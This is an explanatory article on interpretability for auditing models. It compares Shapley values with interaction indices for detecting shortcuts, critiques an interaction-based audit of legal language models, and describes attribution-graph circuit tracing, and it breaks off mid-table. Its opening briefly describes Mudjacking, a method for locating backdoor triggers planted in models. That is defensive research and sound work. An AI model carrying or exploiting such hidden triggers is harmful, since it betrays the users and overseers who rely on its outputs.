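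First-order scores also help when someone already has an input that triggers a fault. *Mudjacking* (2024) uses them to find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. It starts from a misclassified input and a reference input, scores how much each pixel or word contributes to the difference between the model's representations of the two, and treats the cluster of high-scoring pixels or words as the trigger.

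False alarms, where a map highlights a shortcut the model ignores, are a bigger problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images. They compared each method's map of important pixels with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, on a similarity scale where values above 0.75 are high. For dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient map scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

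All four attribution methods in that experiment use gradients, so the result is not evidence against single-feature scores in general. If removing a patch never changes the output, its exact Shapley value is zero, and so is every AND interaction that includes it.

### A cue that depends on another

Exclusive-or is the clearest example of a pattern that interactions show and Shapley values hide. Suppose a lender's model gives a loan file a refusal score of 1 if it contains exactly one of two administrative codes, and 0 if it contains neither or both.

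In a file with both codes, each code adds 1 to the score if the auditor unmasks it first and −1 if second, so its Shapley value is 0. Deleting either code would raise the score from 0 to 1, but their Shapley values make both look irrelevant. The AND interactions are 1 for each code and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the pair.

The zeros come from giving both contexts equal weight. Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding *p* times a variable's pair effects to its own effect converts a pairwise weighted Banzhaf explanation into first-order scores, where *p* is the probability of keeping each variable. Here each code's score is 1 − 2*p*, which is 0 at *p* = 0.5 but −0.8 at *p* = 0.9. An auditor who masks lightly would therefore notice that both codes matter, but could not tell from these scores whether each code independently lowers the model's output by 0.8.

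An auditor could also compare Shapley values across files. A code has a value of 1 when it is the only code in a file, so a different value in another file would show that its effect depends on something else. The interaction list shows the dependence directly, from a single file.

Exact exclusive-or rules are probably rare in lending. In a more ordinary combination, where a surname counts only in one postcode, Shapley values split the joint effect equally between the surname and the postcode, so both are flagged. The BERT results are consistent with this, since gradient size found 95% of the planted words in the word-in-context test. But high ranks for two words do not show that neither has an effect alone, and Bastings and colleagues note that such scores do not reveal interactions between features.

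Their ordered pairs would also be hard to detect with interactions. Masking either word removes the cue, so the pair should have a joint effect. That effect would favour one label in half the files and the other label in the rest, depending on which word came first. Because word order is not one of the input variables, an auditor who kept only interactions with a consistent sign might discard the pair as noise.

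Tests on tabular data with known interactions provide better evidence. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, fitted models to artificial data and checked whether the strongest pairs in each explanation were the ones built into the data. Dedicated interaction indices reached a precision of 0.91 to 0.95. On real datasets, the two features acted differently in 45% to 57% of pairs with nearly identical SHAP values. For example, one might affect the prediction on its own, while the other did so only in combination with another feature.

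Even a correct interaction value can leave the rule unclear. Suppose masking replaces a warning sign with its value from another applicant's file, where each sign is independently present half the time:

| Rule and file | Nothing replaced | First sign replaced | Second sign replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough; both present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
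| Both signs needed; only the first present | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

In the top row, each sign makes the other unnecessary. In the bottom row, the sign that is present has no effect because the other is missing. Oh found that interaction values alone never distinguished these two situations. He therefore compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in the actual file, and checks what the remaining features do without it. This method identified the two situations correctly about 75% of the time. Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, so an auditor can keep the existing index and add the comparison. Each administrative code has an effect of +1 alone and −1 when the other is present, which his method would label "reversed".

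Pairwise explanations have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024) used BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image. They found that a medical image model judged two X-rays of COVID-19 patients to be similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on that model was 88.6% accurate overall but wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy cases in the more varied part of the data.

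BiLRP also showed that the general-purpose model CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every truck image lowered the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. This test matters more than the picture of matching logos because it shows that the shortcut affects decisions. The study did not test first-order maps, and a map of either image alone might also have highlighted the text or logo.

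### A property that is not an input variable

Li and Zhang created a colour shortcut in a dataset where networks had to distinguish birds from background. They tinted all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on the original images and again on the altered ones, then measured

κ = the strength of salient interactions with more than two patches ÷ the strength of all salient interactions,

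averaged over the images. The share fell when colour gave the answer away. Li and Zhang conclude that the networks had collapsed into simple models that no longer combined patches to recognize a bird.

The shortcut thus showed up as missing interactions. No entry in the list can represent "blue" alone, because the input variables are patches, and masking a patch removes its colour, shape and texture together. An auditor would see several patches with individual effects and have to work out what they had in common.

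A low κ is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Li and Zhang had networks trained on untinted images, but an auditor usually has only the suspect model. Some legitimate tasks need few combinations, and a shortcut based on exclusive-or would add interactions instead of removing them. The experiment shows that a shortcut can change the overall pattern of interactions, but it does not provide a threshold for detecting shortcuts.

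All four first-order attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested had similar trouble showing that a model relied on a blurred background, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

One solution is to make the suspected property an input variable. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free ones. A map of important pixels mostly highlighted the real defects, but it also gave some weight to the background without showing why. The researchers then placed a mathematical transformation and its inverse in front of the model, which left its output unchanged but let them attribute that output to image frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the background weight came from high frequencies, or very fine detail.

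This predicted a real failure. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method that smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A first-order explanation was enough here once the variables included frequency. An auditor who suspects colour could treat "original colours or greyscale" as one variable, then check its interactions with the image patches. For a loan file, the variable could be whether the file uses its original wording or a shorter version with the same facts.

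An auditor can also build the suspected property into the output score. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images but may rely on what is usually true in text. Its score measures how far each group of inputs moves the answer towards the one language alone would suggest, and Shapley values divide that movement among the words and image patches. The score directly measures whether the model ignores the picture, a property that is not itself a word or a patch. Both solutions require the auditor to suspect the property first.

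### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

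| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores user-chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat less enthusiastic, but only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure for comparing all kinds of explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argued that some may be effective after all. Neither experiment settles whether interaction-based explanations help, and a longer list with more complicated entries could easily be harder for people to use.

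Interaction-based explanations, like every method that removes parts of an input, also cannot show how a model responds to a cue the input lacks. For example, masking patches of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot show what the model would do if the tag were there. The auditor needs examples that contain the cue, or has to add it to existing ones.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

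The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than random guessing also applies to the search for shortcuts. Both methods compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it, so their scores also depend on how the model behaves there. The proof keeps the model's response near the input fixed and changes its response elsewhere to give the feature any chosen score. A feature can therefore score zero whether the model ignores it or reacts strongly to it.

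The theorem covers the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tests changed a feature by up to 10% of its range, whereas a hospital tag is either present or absent. They are therefore stronger evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small rise in income than against using it to find a tag.

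*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that single-feature attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proved that scores for groups of features can succeed, which supports the idea of assigning effects to sets. But its method builds those groups into the network, so it does not help an auditor who receives a finished model.

A full list of AND interactions avoids part of the problem, because it gives the model's exact output when the auditor masks the tag. But it covers only two values of each variable, the actual one and the baseline. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is 30,000. Two models can agree at both incomes, and so have identical interactions, even though only one of them refuses everyone who earns between 38,000 and 39,000.

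Querying the model at intermediate values closes this gap. Bilodeau and colleagues give the detection rate after *n* random queries as 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)^*n*, where δ is the range searched and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. The formula assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. For a 5% range and a 1% change, five queries detect a single feature's effect at least 92% of the time. Searching ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%, so the method works best when the auditor already has a short list of suspected features.

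### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have planted shortcuts in a model and compared how often interactions and single-feature scores find them.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) has nearly the data needed to answer this question. Its noisy images contain small geometric shapes, so the informative pixels are known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes an exclusive-or version in which the class depends on the signs of two shapes. But both papers evaluate maps that give each pixel one score.

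*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations based on single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases, using BERT and BART models, but it doesn't test planted shortcuts. Removing the top-ranked words changed the prediction most often when the ranking came from single-word scores. Phrase pairs did better when the model was given only the top-ranked words, and they helped a second model reproduce the first model's answers.

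| Study | Known shortcut | First-order scores | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | Planted words | Yes | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag, stripes and blur | Yes | No |
| *XAI-TRIS* | Known shapes, not shortcuts | Yes | No |
| Li and Zhang | Colour | No | Yes |
| Oh | Known interactions, not shortcuts | Not for finding pairs | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
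| Baniecki and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butler and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

The removal result from Sun and colleagues is the closest to an auditor's question, and it favours single words. But their tasks involve two texts, such as a claim and its evidence, and every pair must combine one part of each. If a classifier reacts to the word "not" in the claim alone, the pair methods can only report that word together with some part of the evidence.

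Butler and colleagues looked for the words, sentences or image patches whose removal would change a model's output most. Removing the sets chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO, a first-order method that scores each part separately. ProxySPEX can account for redundant parts, where removing one has little effect unless the other is removed too.

Bastings and colleagues have released their altered datasets and models, so someone could run the missing comparison now. The test would count how often the planted pair is the strongest interaction, and how often the same pair stands out in a model trained without the shortcut. For a 20-word sentence, the largest budget that Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX would be about 690 model runs. On BERT, a simple gradient score already ranks 95% to 99% of the planted words at the top, so any advantage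 of interactions would have to come from showing how the words jointly affect the model's output.

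## What did an interaction-based audit of legal language models find?

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen and colleagues used interactions to audit four language models on legal judgments, a task where bad reasons could do real harm. They gave the models descriptions of legal cases and examined the interactions behind their judgments. They concluded that more than half of the interaction effects were unreasonable or wrong, even when the judgments were correct. The audit showed that models reacted to words that should not matter, but its main measure is hard to interpret, and much simpler tests would have exposed the clearest problems.

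### How the audit worked

Two of the models were general-purpose (Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) and two specialized in law. SaulLM-7B-Instruct was trained on English legal texts and BAI-Law-13B on Chinese ones. The cases came from three Chinese datasets (CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN) and two English ones (criminal cases from LegalBench and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, or ECtHR). The general models were tested in both languages and each legal model only in its own. Each test used 100 randomly selected cases.

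For each case, the audit went as follows:

1. Two lawyers with over ten years of experience chose ten informative phrases as input variables. The rest of the text stayed fixed.
2. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase, with the majority deciding. A relevant phrase is a direct reason for the judgment. An irrelevant phrase gives background, such as the time of day. A forbidden phrase is sensitive but misleading, such as a crime committed by someone other than the defendant in question.
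3. The researchers ran the model on all 1,024 masked versions and extracted the sparsest AND and OR interactions they could find, using baseline values also trained for sparsity.
4. They divided the effect *I*(*S*) of each salient interaction into a reliable part *R*(*S*) and an unreliable remainder.

An AND interaction is entirely reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Otherwise, it is entirely unreliable. An OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, so

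*R*(*S*) = *I*(*S*) × (number of relevant phrases in *S*) / |*S*|.

The reliable share of a judgment is then

Σ |*R*(*S*)| / Σ |*I*(*S*)|, added up over all salient AND and OR interactions.

"Reliable" means only that an effect fits the annotators' labels. It doesn't mean that the effect would appear again if someone repeated the audit.

Because the rule treats AND and OR interactions differently, the reliable share depends on how the extraction splits the output between them. Suppose annotators for the loan model mark the missed payment as relevant and the postcode and surname as forbidden. The reliable share is then 20% for the AND-only list and 27% for the mixed list, although both lists have the same total strength and match the same eight scores. Chen and colleagues do not report how much their shares change when they repeat the extraction.

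### The overall results

None of the four models had a high reliable share, and specialized legal training did not fix this. Chen and colleagues say that over half of the interactions represent unreasonable or incorrect justifications. But the measure is a share of the interactions' total strength, not of their number, so a few strong interactions can determine the result.

They also measured how far positive and negative effects cancel:

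cancelled share = 1 − (|sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects|) / total strength.

| Dataset | Qwen | DeepSeek | BAI-Law | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 62.7% | – |
| LeCaRD | 78.7% | 65.6% | 85.4% | – |
| LEVEN | 78.4% | 77.6% | 83.7% | – |
| LegalBench | 75.3% | 83.1% | – | 76.6% |
| ECtHR | 98.3% | 96.2% | – | 30.0% |

In 14 of the 15 combinations, more than 60% of the total strength cancelled. The exception was SaulLM on the human rights cases, where 30% cancelled, compared with more than 96% for the two general models on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues do not explain this difference.

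They interpret cancellation as a sign of ambiguity, and say that more reliable models typically have less of it. But a good legal judgment also has to weigh evidence against a charge, so the score for assault should go down if a file suggests self-defence. Effects can also cancel almost completely without any ambiguity, as they did in the lender's five-sign rule.

### The assault case

In the most detailed example, two defendants, Andy and Bob, deceive Charlie and argue with him. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing slight injuries. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. Asked about Andy, SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law answered "intentional injury", and both answers were correct under the relevant country's law.

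The annotators marked "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" as relevant. They marked "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" as forbidden because these phrases describe what Bob did. The reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. These were some of SaulLM's strongest effects:

| Phrase | Label | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | Relevant | 0.47 |
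| bit | Relevant | 0.33 |
| death | Forbidden | −1.04 |
| with a shovel | Forbidden | 0.93 |
| injuring | Forbidden | 0.19 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model tends to associate sensitive words, such as weapons, with a judgment instead of basing the judgment on who did what. The table gives some reason to suspect this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The two largest flagged effects belong to single phrases, "death" and "with a shovel", so an auditor could have found that these phrases mattered by masking one phrase at a time, without computing any combinations. Masking all four forbidden phrases in the otherwise complete file would be a better test, because it would show how much Bob's actions affect the judgment of Andy. The researchers ran this version as one of the 1,024, but they do not report its score.

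The effects in the table were also measured on a very different file from the one the model judged, because all the other phrases were masked. With only "death" visible, a reader learns that Charlie died but almost nothing about what Andy did. A careful lawyer might also become less confident that assault was the right charge. The annotators labelled "death" after reading the whole story, but the audit applies their label to an effect measured with nearly all of it masked.

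In the complete file, the three forbidden effects in the table largely cancel, adding up to about 0.08. The reliable share uses absolute values, so it counts them as 2.16 and doesn't measure how much the phrases involved changed this judgment. A model that gives too much weight to Bob's shovel and offsets it with Bob's victim is still worrying, because the two effects might not cancel in another case.

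The labels are open to some dispute. Andy and Bob are co-defendants, and in many legal systems courts can hold people who attack someone together responsible for each other's actions. Three of the sixteen annotators marked "hit" as relevant to Andy, and one marked "death" as relevant to him.

Asking the same model what crime Bob committed would be a more direct test of whether it confuses the two men. If it answered "assault" for Andy and "murder" for Bob, it would at least be using the names to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues do not report this test.

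### The robbery case

Another example concerns discrimination. Andy, a judge, is walking home alone after work late on a Wednesday night when two men with a knife follow him and rob him. SaulLM named the crime as "robbery", but it answered "not mentioned" when the researchers changed the victim from a judge to a volunteer.

They tried five occupations:

| Victim's occupation | Answer | Occupation alone | Occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" | Reliable share |
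|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 0.13 | not among the strongest | 82.6% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | not among the strongest | 0.06 | 84.0% |

The changed answers are good evidence that the victim's occupation affected the judgment, which it shouldn't. That evidence came from replacing a word and rerunning the model, not from the interactions. Chen and colleagues argue that the interactions explain why the answer changed, but their own numbers contradict this.

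They point out that the joint effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" falls from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. But for the programmer it is also 0.22, and the effect of the occupation alone is 0.20, slightly more than for the judge. The model gave different answers for the judge and the programmer even though these two effects are nearly identical.

One likely reason is that the audit explained the score for "robbery" in all five versions, even when the model answered "not mentioned". The model's answer depends on how the scores of the possible answers compare. Suppose the model gives "robbery" a probability of 40% in every version, but gives "not mentioned" 35% when the victim is a judge and 45% when he is a programmer. The answer changes, but every interaction behind the robbery score could stay the same. To explain the change, the auditor would have to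 examine the difference between the two scores.

An auditor could not detect the changed answers from the reliable share either. It rises slightly from the judge to the volunteer, and the shares for the two changed answers lie within the range of the other three. On the same case, BAI-Law's share moved more, from 78.9% for a judge to 87.1% for a policeman, even though its answer was "robbery" for all five occupations.

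The sorting rule makes this worse. All sixteen annotators marked the occupation as irrelevant and "belongings" as relevant, so an AND interaction that contains both is entirely reliable under the rule. The 0.22 that Chen and colleagues present as evidence of bias therefore counts in the model's favour. If the annotators had marked the occupation as forbidden, the same effect would be unreliable. An auditor looking for discrimination should mark every protected or suspicious characteristic as forbidden.

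It is also unclear what kind of bias the answers show. SaulLM kept its answer for the three law-related occupations and changed it for the other two. If three of the five occupations were picked at random, they would be the law-related ones one time in ten. "Not mentioned" may also be a literal response to the question, since the file describes a robbery but does not mention a charge. Testing more occupations and files would help distinguish a preference for legal professions from an unstable answer.

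In other examples, the researchers varied the defendant's occupation. In a theft case, changing the defendant from a lawyer to a programmer changed SaulLM's answer from "larceny" to "theft", which are near-synonyms, and lowered the reliable share from 63.7% to 57.3%. In an injury case, BAI-Law's reliable share was nearly the same for a "former thief" (41.3%) as for a miner (40.1%), although calling the defendant a former thief seems more likely to cause prejudice.

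### What counts as a low share?

A third kind of example tests whether models react to emotional language. In one, Andy insults Bob, "dissatisfaction" and "anger" spread, and the two begin to fight. Andy throws a punch that leaves Bob in a coma. For SaulLM, "threw a punch" had the strongest effect, at 0.79, but "dissatisfaction" also added 0.30. The reliable share was 76.9% for SaulLM and 77.0% for BAI-Law.

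It is tempting to conclude that the models reasoned much better here than in the assault case, where the shares were 41.5% and 44.5%. But the labels make a high share easier to reach in some cases than in others. The table shows what share we would expect if the interactions were equally strong and involved phrases chosen at random:

| | Fight | Assault | Robbery (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 2, 4 | 3, 7, 0 |
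| Random single phrases | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Random AND pairs | 67% | 31% | 53% |
| Random AND sets of any size | 94% | 6% | 88% |
| Random OR sets of any size | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| **SaulLM's actual share** | **76.9%** | **41.5%** | **81.4%** |

In the fight case, most large AND sets contain at least one relevant phrase and none contain a forbidden one, so pure noise counts as mostly reliable. In the assault case, most large sets contain a forbidden phrase, so the same noise counts as mostly unreliable. A noisier model could look more reliable in the fight case and less reliable in the assault case.

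This comparison doesn't justify the models' results, since SaulLM's 41.5% share in the assault case is about what it would get if its effects belonged to single phrases picked at random. But a reliable share means little without the share expected by chance for the same labels and a similar mix of orders, which Chen and colleagues do not provide.

The results also depend on the choice of phrases. The researchers added irrelevant words to the cases to test for emotional language and occupational bias. This is a sensible way to look for a weakness, much like planting a shortcut, but it means the resulting shares do not describe ordinary legal files.

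Eight of the published examples include both SaulLM and BAI-Law and test for emotional language or confusion between people. The reliable share ranges from 31.9% to 87.1% and averages about 55% for SaulLM and 53% for BAI-Law. These examples show how much the share varies from case to case, but they don't contradict the overall result because they were not a random sample.

Disagreement among annotators is probably a smaller problem. In the three main examples, at least 13 of the 16 agreed on each phrase. Three of them had over eight years of experience as criminal trial judges. But the experts had chosen simple, uncontroversial cases, and agreement would probably be lower in a difficult one.

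### Does the audit say anything about long chains of reasoning?

Most of the interaction strength belonged to sets of only a few phrases. Chen and colleagues argue that the models essentially guess from simple interactions of local words, "even just like a bag-of-the-words model". They say this challenges the assumption that language models can reason through long chains.

The experiment can't show that a model's chain of reasoning is an illusion, because it kept the model from using one. For the CAIL2018 cases, the prompt called for the charge in one word and ended with "The specific charge is", so even DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to write out its reasoning first, had to answer immediately. The audit then explained the score of that fixed answer.

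Even when a model answers immediately, low-order interactions don't necessarily mean it is guessing. The output score is the sum of the log-odds of the tokens in the answer. Independent pieces of evidence are correctly combined by adding their effects on the log-odds, which requires no interactions above order one. A simple case with one obvious act and one obvious injury may need nothing more complicated.

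The order also depends on how the experts divided the text. In one of their annotation examples, "Andy stabbed Bob with a knife" is a single phrase, so recognizing the attacker, the victim and the weapon together would count as an order-one effect. Low-order effects are also not necessarily local, because the formula does not account for distance and a pair can link the first sentence of a file to the last.

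*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, also from Zhang's group, instead treats low-order interactions as the more reliable kind. Chen and colleagues themselves say that complex interactions usually generalize poorly, so a legal model that relied on complex interactions would face the opposite criticism. Without an independent account of how many facts a judgment should combine, neither a low nor a high order shows that the model reasoned badly.

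To study long chains of reasoning, researchers have to let the model produce them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's GPT 5.4 forecasts the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. It compares prompts that give more or less guidance on what counts as legally meaningful reasoning. GPT 5.4 is also much closer to current systems than the four models in the interaction audit, which have only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

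### Why audit correct answers?

Chen and colleagues' best argument for their method is that accuracy tests become inefficient as models improve, because an auditor has to search through more cases to find each error. Interactions can reveal a questionable dependence in a case the model got right, before it causes an error elsewhere. They compare this to the difference between a fair procedure and a fair outcome.

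They also argue that several charges may be acceptable in the same case. A model that chooses between them for bad reasons would interfere with a decision that belongs to the judge, even if its answer looked correct. This is a convincing reason to examine more than accuracy, but it is an equally good reason to use simpler methods, such as masking a phrase or changing an occupation.

The paper illustrates the advantage of interactions over single-feature scores with the sentence "this movie is not bad", in which "not" and "bad" together reverse the sentiment. The legal examples contain little this clear. Their most striking effects come from single phrases, and the joint effect highlighted in the robbery case does not explain why the answer changed.

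Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to use the results in training but don't test any of them. Developers could give more weight to examples that a model answers correctly but with a low reliable share, write altered cases that target its weaknesses, or include the share in the reward for reinforcement learning. They could also train two models together and penalize differences between their interactions.

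Rewarding the share directly would be risky because the sorting rule accepts any AND interaction between an irrelevant phrase and a relevant one. A model could improve its score by replacing a separate effect of "a judge" with a joint effect of "a judge" and "robbed", and still treat victims differently because of their occupation.

The researchers describe their audit as a warning based on examples and say that current models are too flawed for a meaningful benchmark of individual interactions. They acknowledge that their three kinds of phrase do not cover every problem, that they cannot examine every kind of case, and that laws differ between countries. When they compared the two legal models, they explained only cases that the models had judged correctly, to avoid ambiguity. The results therefore cannot show whether a low reliable share predicts errors, which a court deciding whether to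 use such a model would most want to know.

An auditor could test that with the same method by computing the share for many cases, changing irrelevant details in each, and checking whether the model changes its answer more often when the share is low. No published study appears to have done this or replicated the audit with other annotators.

### Other applications

Chen and colleagues also apply interactions to a network that detects pedestrians. They divided each of three images into ten regions and examined the 60 strongest interactions. They flagged interactions between pedestrian and background regions, and interactions among many regions, as possibly unreliable. In the first image, the positive effects add up to about 49.0 and the negative ones to −47.9, while the model's output is only 2.19. An error of 2% in the positive total would be almost half as large as the output, so it would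 be unwise to draw strong conclusions from any single interaction.

Background regions are harder to judge than Bob's shovel. A road or pavement may be legitimate evidence that a tall shape is a pedestrian, but it may also be a shortcut that fails when someone appears in an unusual place. The auditor would have to place the same pedestrian against a different background to find out.

In *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025), Deng, who has worked with Zhang on interactions, presents them as a way to improve models' performance, generalization and defences against adversarial attacks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* proposes using them to decide when to stop fine-tuning. But a developer can already detect overfitting with far less computation from the gap between test and training loss, so interactions would be worth computing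 only if they gave an earlier or more specific warning.

The fine-tuning study also points out that monitoring requires only the distribution of interactions, so a small sample of important words may be enough. Sampling would greatly reduce computation, but it suits a developer tracking general trends better than an auditor looking for one discriminatory phrase, because the sample might omit that phrase.

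At least one commercial product uses interactions. According to the same study, they have been used on trading models, pedestrian detectors for autonomous driving and industrial model evaluation. For industrial use, the study cites the website of SymTrustAI, which bills itself as "the world's first verifiable AI mechanistic diagnostic platform". That is the company's own description, not evidence that the product finds faults. Masking inputs also cannot, on its own, show that a diagnosis is mechanistic. Before relying on such a service, a buyer could test whether it can tell models with planted faults from models without them.

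## Do interactions or circuits tell an auditor more?

Circuit analysis can find internal steps between a model's input and output that a list of interactions can't show, however much masking is done. But it needs much more access and labour than computing interactions, and it gives a usable account of only some prompts.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Current language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between word positions, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so a trace through neurons is hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replace the neurons with learned features that are easier to label. They trace one output as follows:

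1. **Train a transcoder.** A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the MLP layers with features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
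2. **Build a replacement model for one prompt.** The features take the place of the MLP neurons, and the attention patterns stay fixed as they were in the original run. Error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. An edge's strength is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight that connects source and target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
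4. **Prune it.** The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. **Label it.** A researcher reads texts on which each feature is active, names the feature and groups similar ones.
6. **Test it.** The researcher suppresses or activates a group of features in the original model, and checks whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

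The replacement model's output in step 2 matches the original model's exactly only because the error nodes make up any difference. Like universal matching, this match would hold even if the features had nothing to do with how the model works, so the evidence about mechanism has to come from step 6.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

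The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, "capital" features activated "say a capital" features, and the two together promoted "say Austin". There were also direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers fixed their labels and groups before running these tests on the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
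| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The swap is the most convincing of the four tests because the prompt still contains "Dallas". If the model had used only a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, changing its internal representation of the state should not have produced the capital of California.

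The tests don't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The researchers suppressed a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which disturbs the model more than switching them off would. This shows that the intermediate step can control the answer, but the direct route may also have been enough to produce it.

### The same prompt as a list of interactions

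Suppose an auditor measures a model's score for "Austin" with "capital" and "Dallas" each masked or visible. In a made-up but plausible case, the score might be 0 with both masked, 1 with only "capital" visible, 2 with only "Dallas" visible and 8 with both visible. The AND interaction of the pair is then 8 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 5. The auditor learns that the model needs the city and the request for a capital together, and that the combination adds 5 to the score beyond what the two words add separately.

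No entry in the list can represent Texas, because the word is not in the prompt. A model that worked out the state and a model that had memorized the answer would have the same interactions if they gave the same scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do both, so the 5 would combine the two routes.

An auditor without internal access could still look for indirect signs of the intermediate step. If a model wrongly says a small town is in Oklahoma, and also names Oklahoma's capital and governor when asked for those of the town's state, it probably works out the state first. But the auditor would need several prompts and some luck to find such an error, and the model could have memorized all three wrong answers.

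The hidden step matters in the loan example too. A joint effect of postcode and surname might mean that the model penalizes that exact combination, or that it infers the applicant's ethnicity from the two and penalizes that. In the second case, the model would also penalize other combinations that suggest the same ethnicity. An auditor using interactions could discover this only by examining many more files, while a graph might contain an ethnicity feature that the auditor could suppress.

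On a prompt like this, interactions have the advantage that an AND interaction measures joint dependence directly, although only between parts of the input. In a circuit graph, the edges into a feature add up, so they don't show whether the feature needs all its inputs. Suppose two edges of strength 1 lead to a feature that is active only above a threshold. The feature needs both inputs if the threshold is 1.5, but either one is enough if it is 0.5. The edges look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check the threshold or suppress each input separately.

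### How often the graphs work, and what they omit

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. When they studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word before the line began in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

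The measurements by Ameisen and colleagues give some idea of how much is missing. Some come from Haiku and others from a smaller 18-layer model:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
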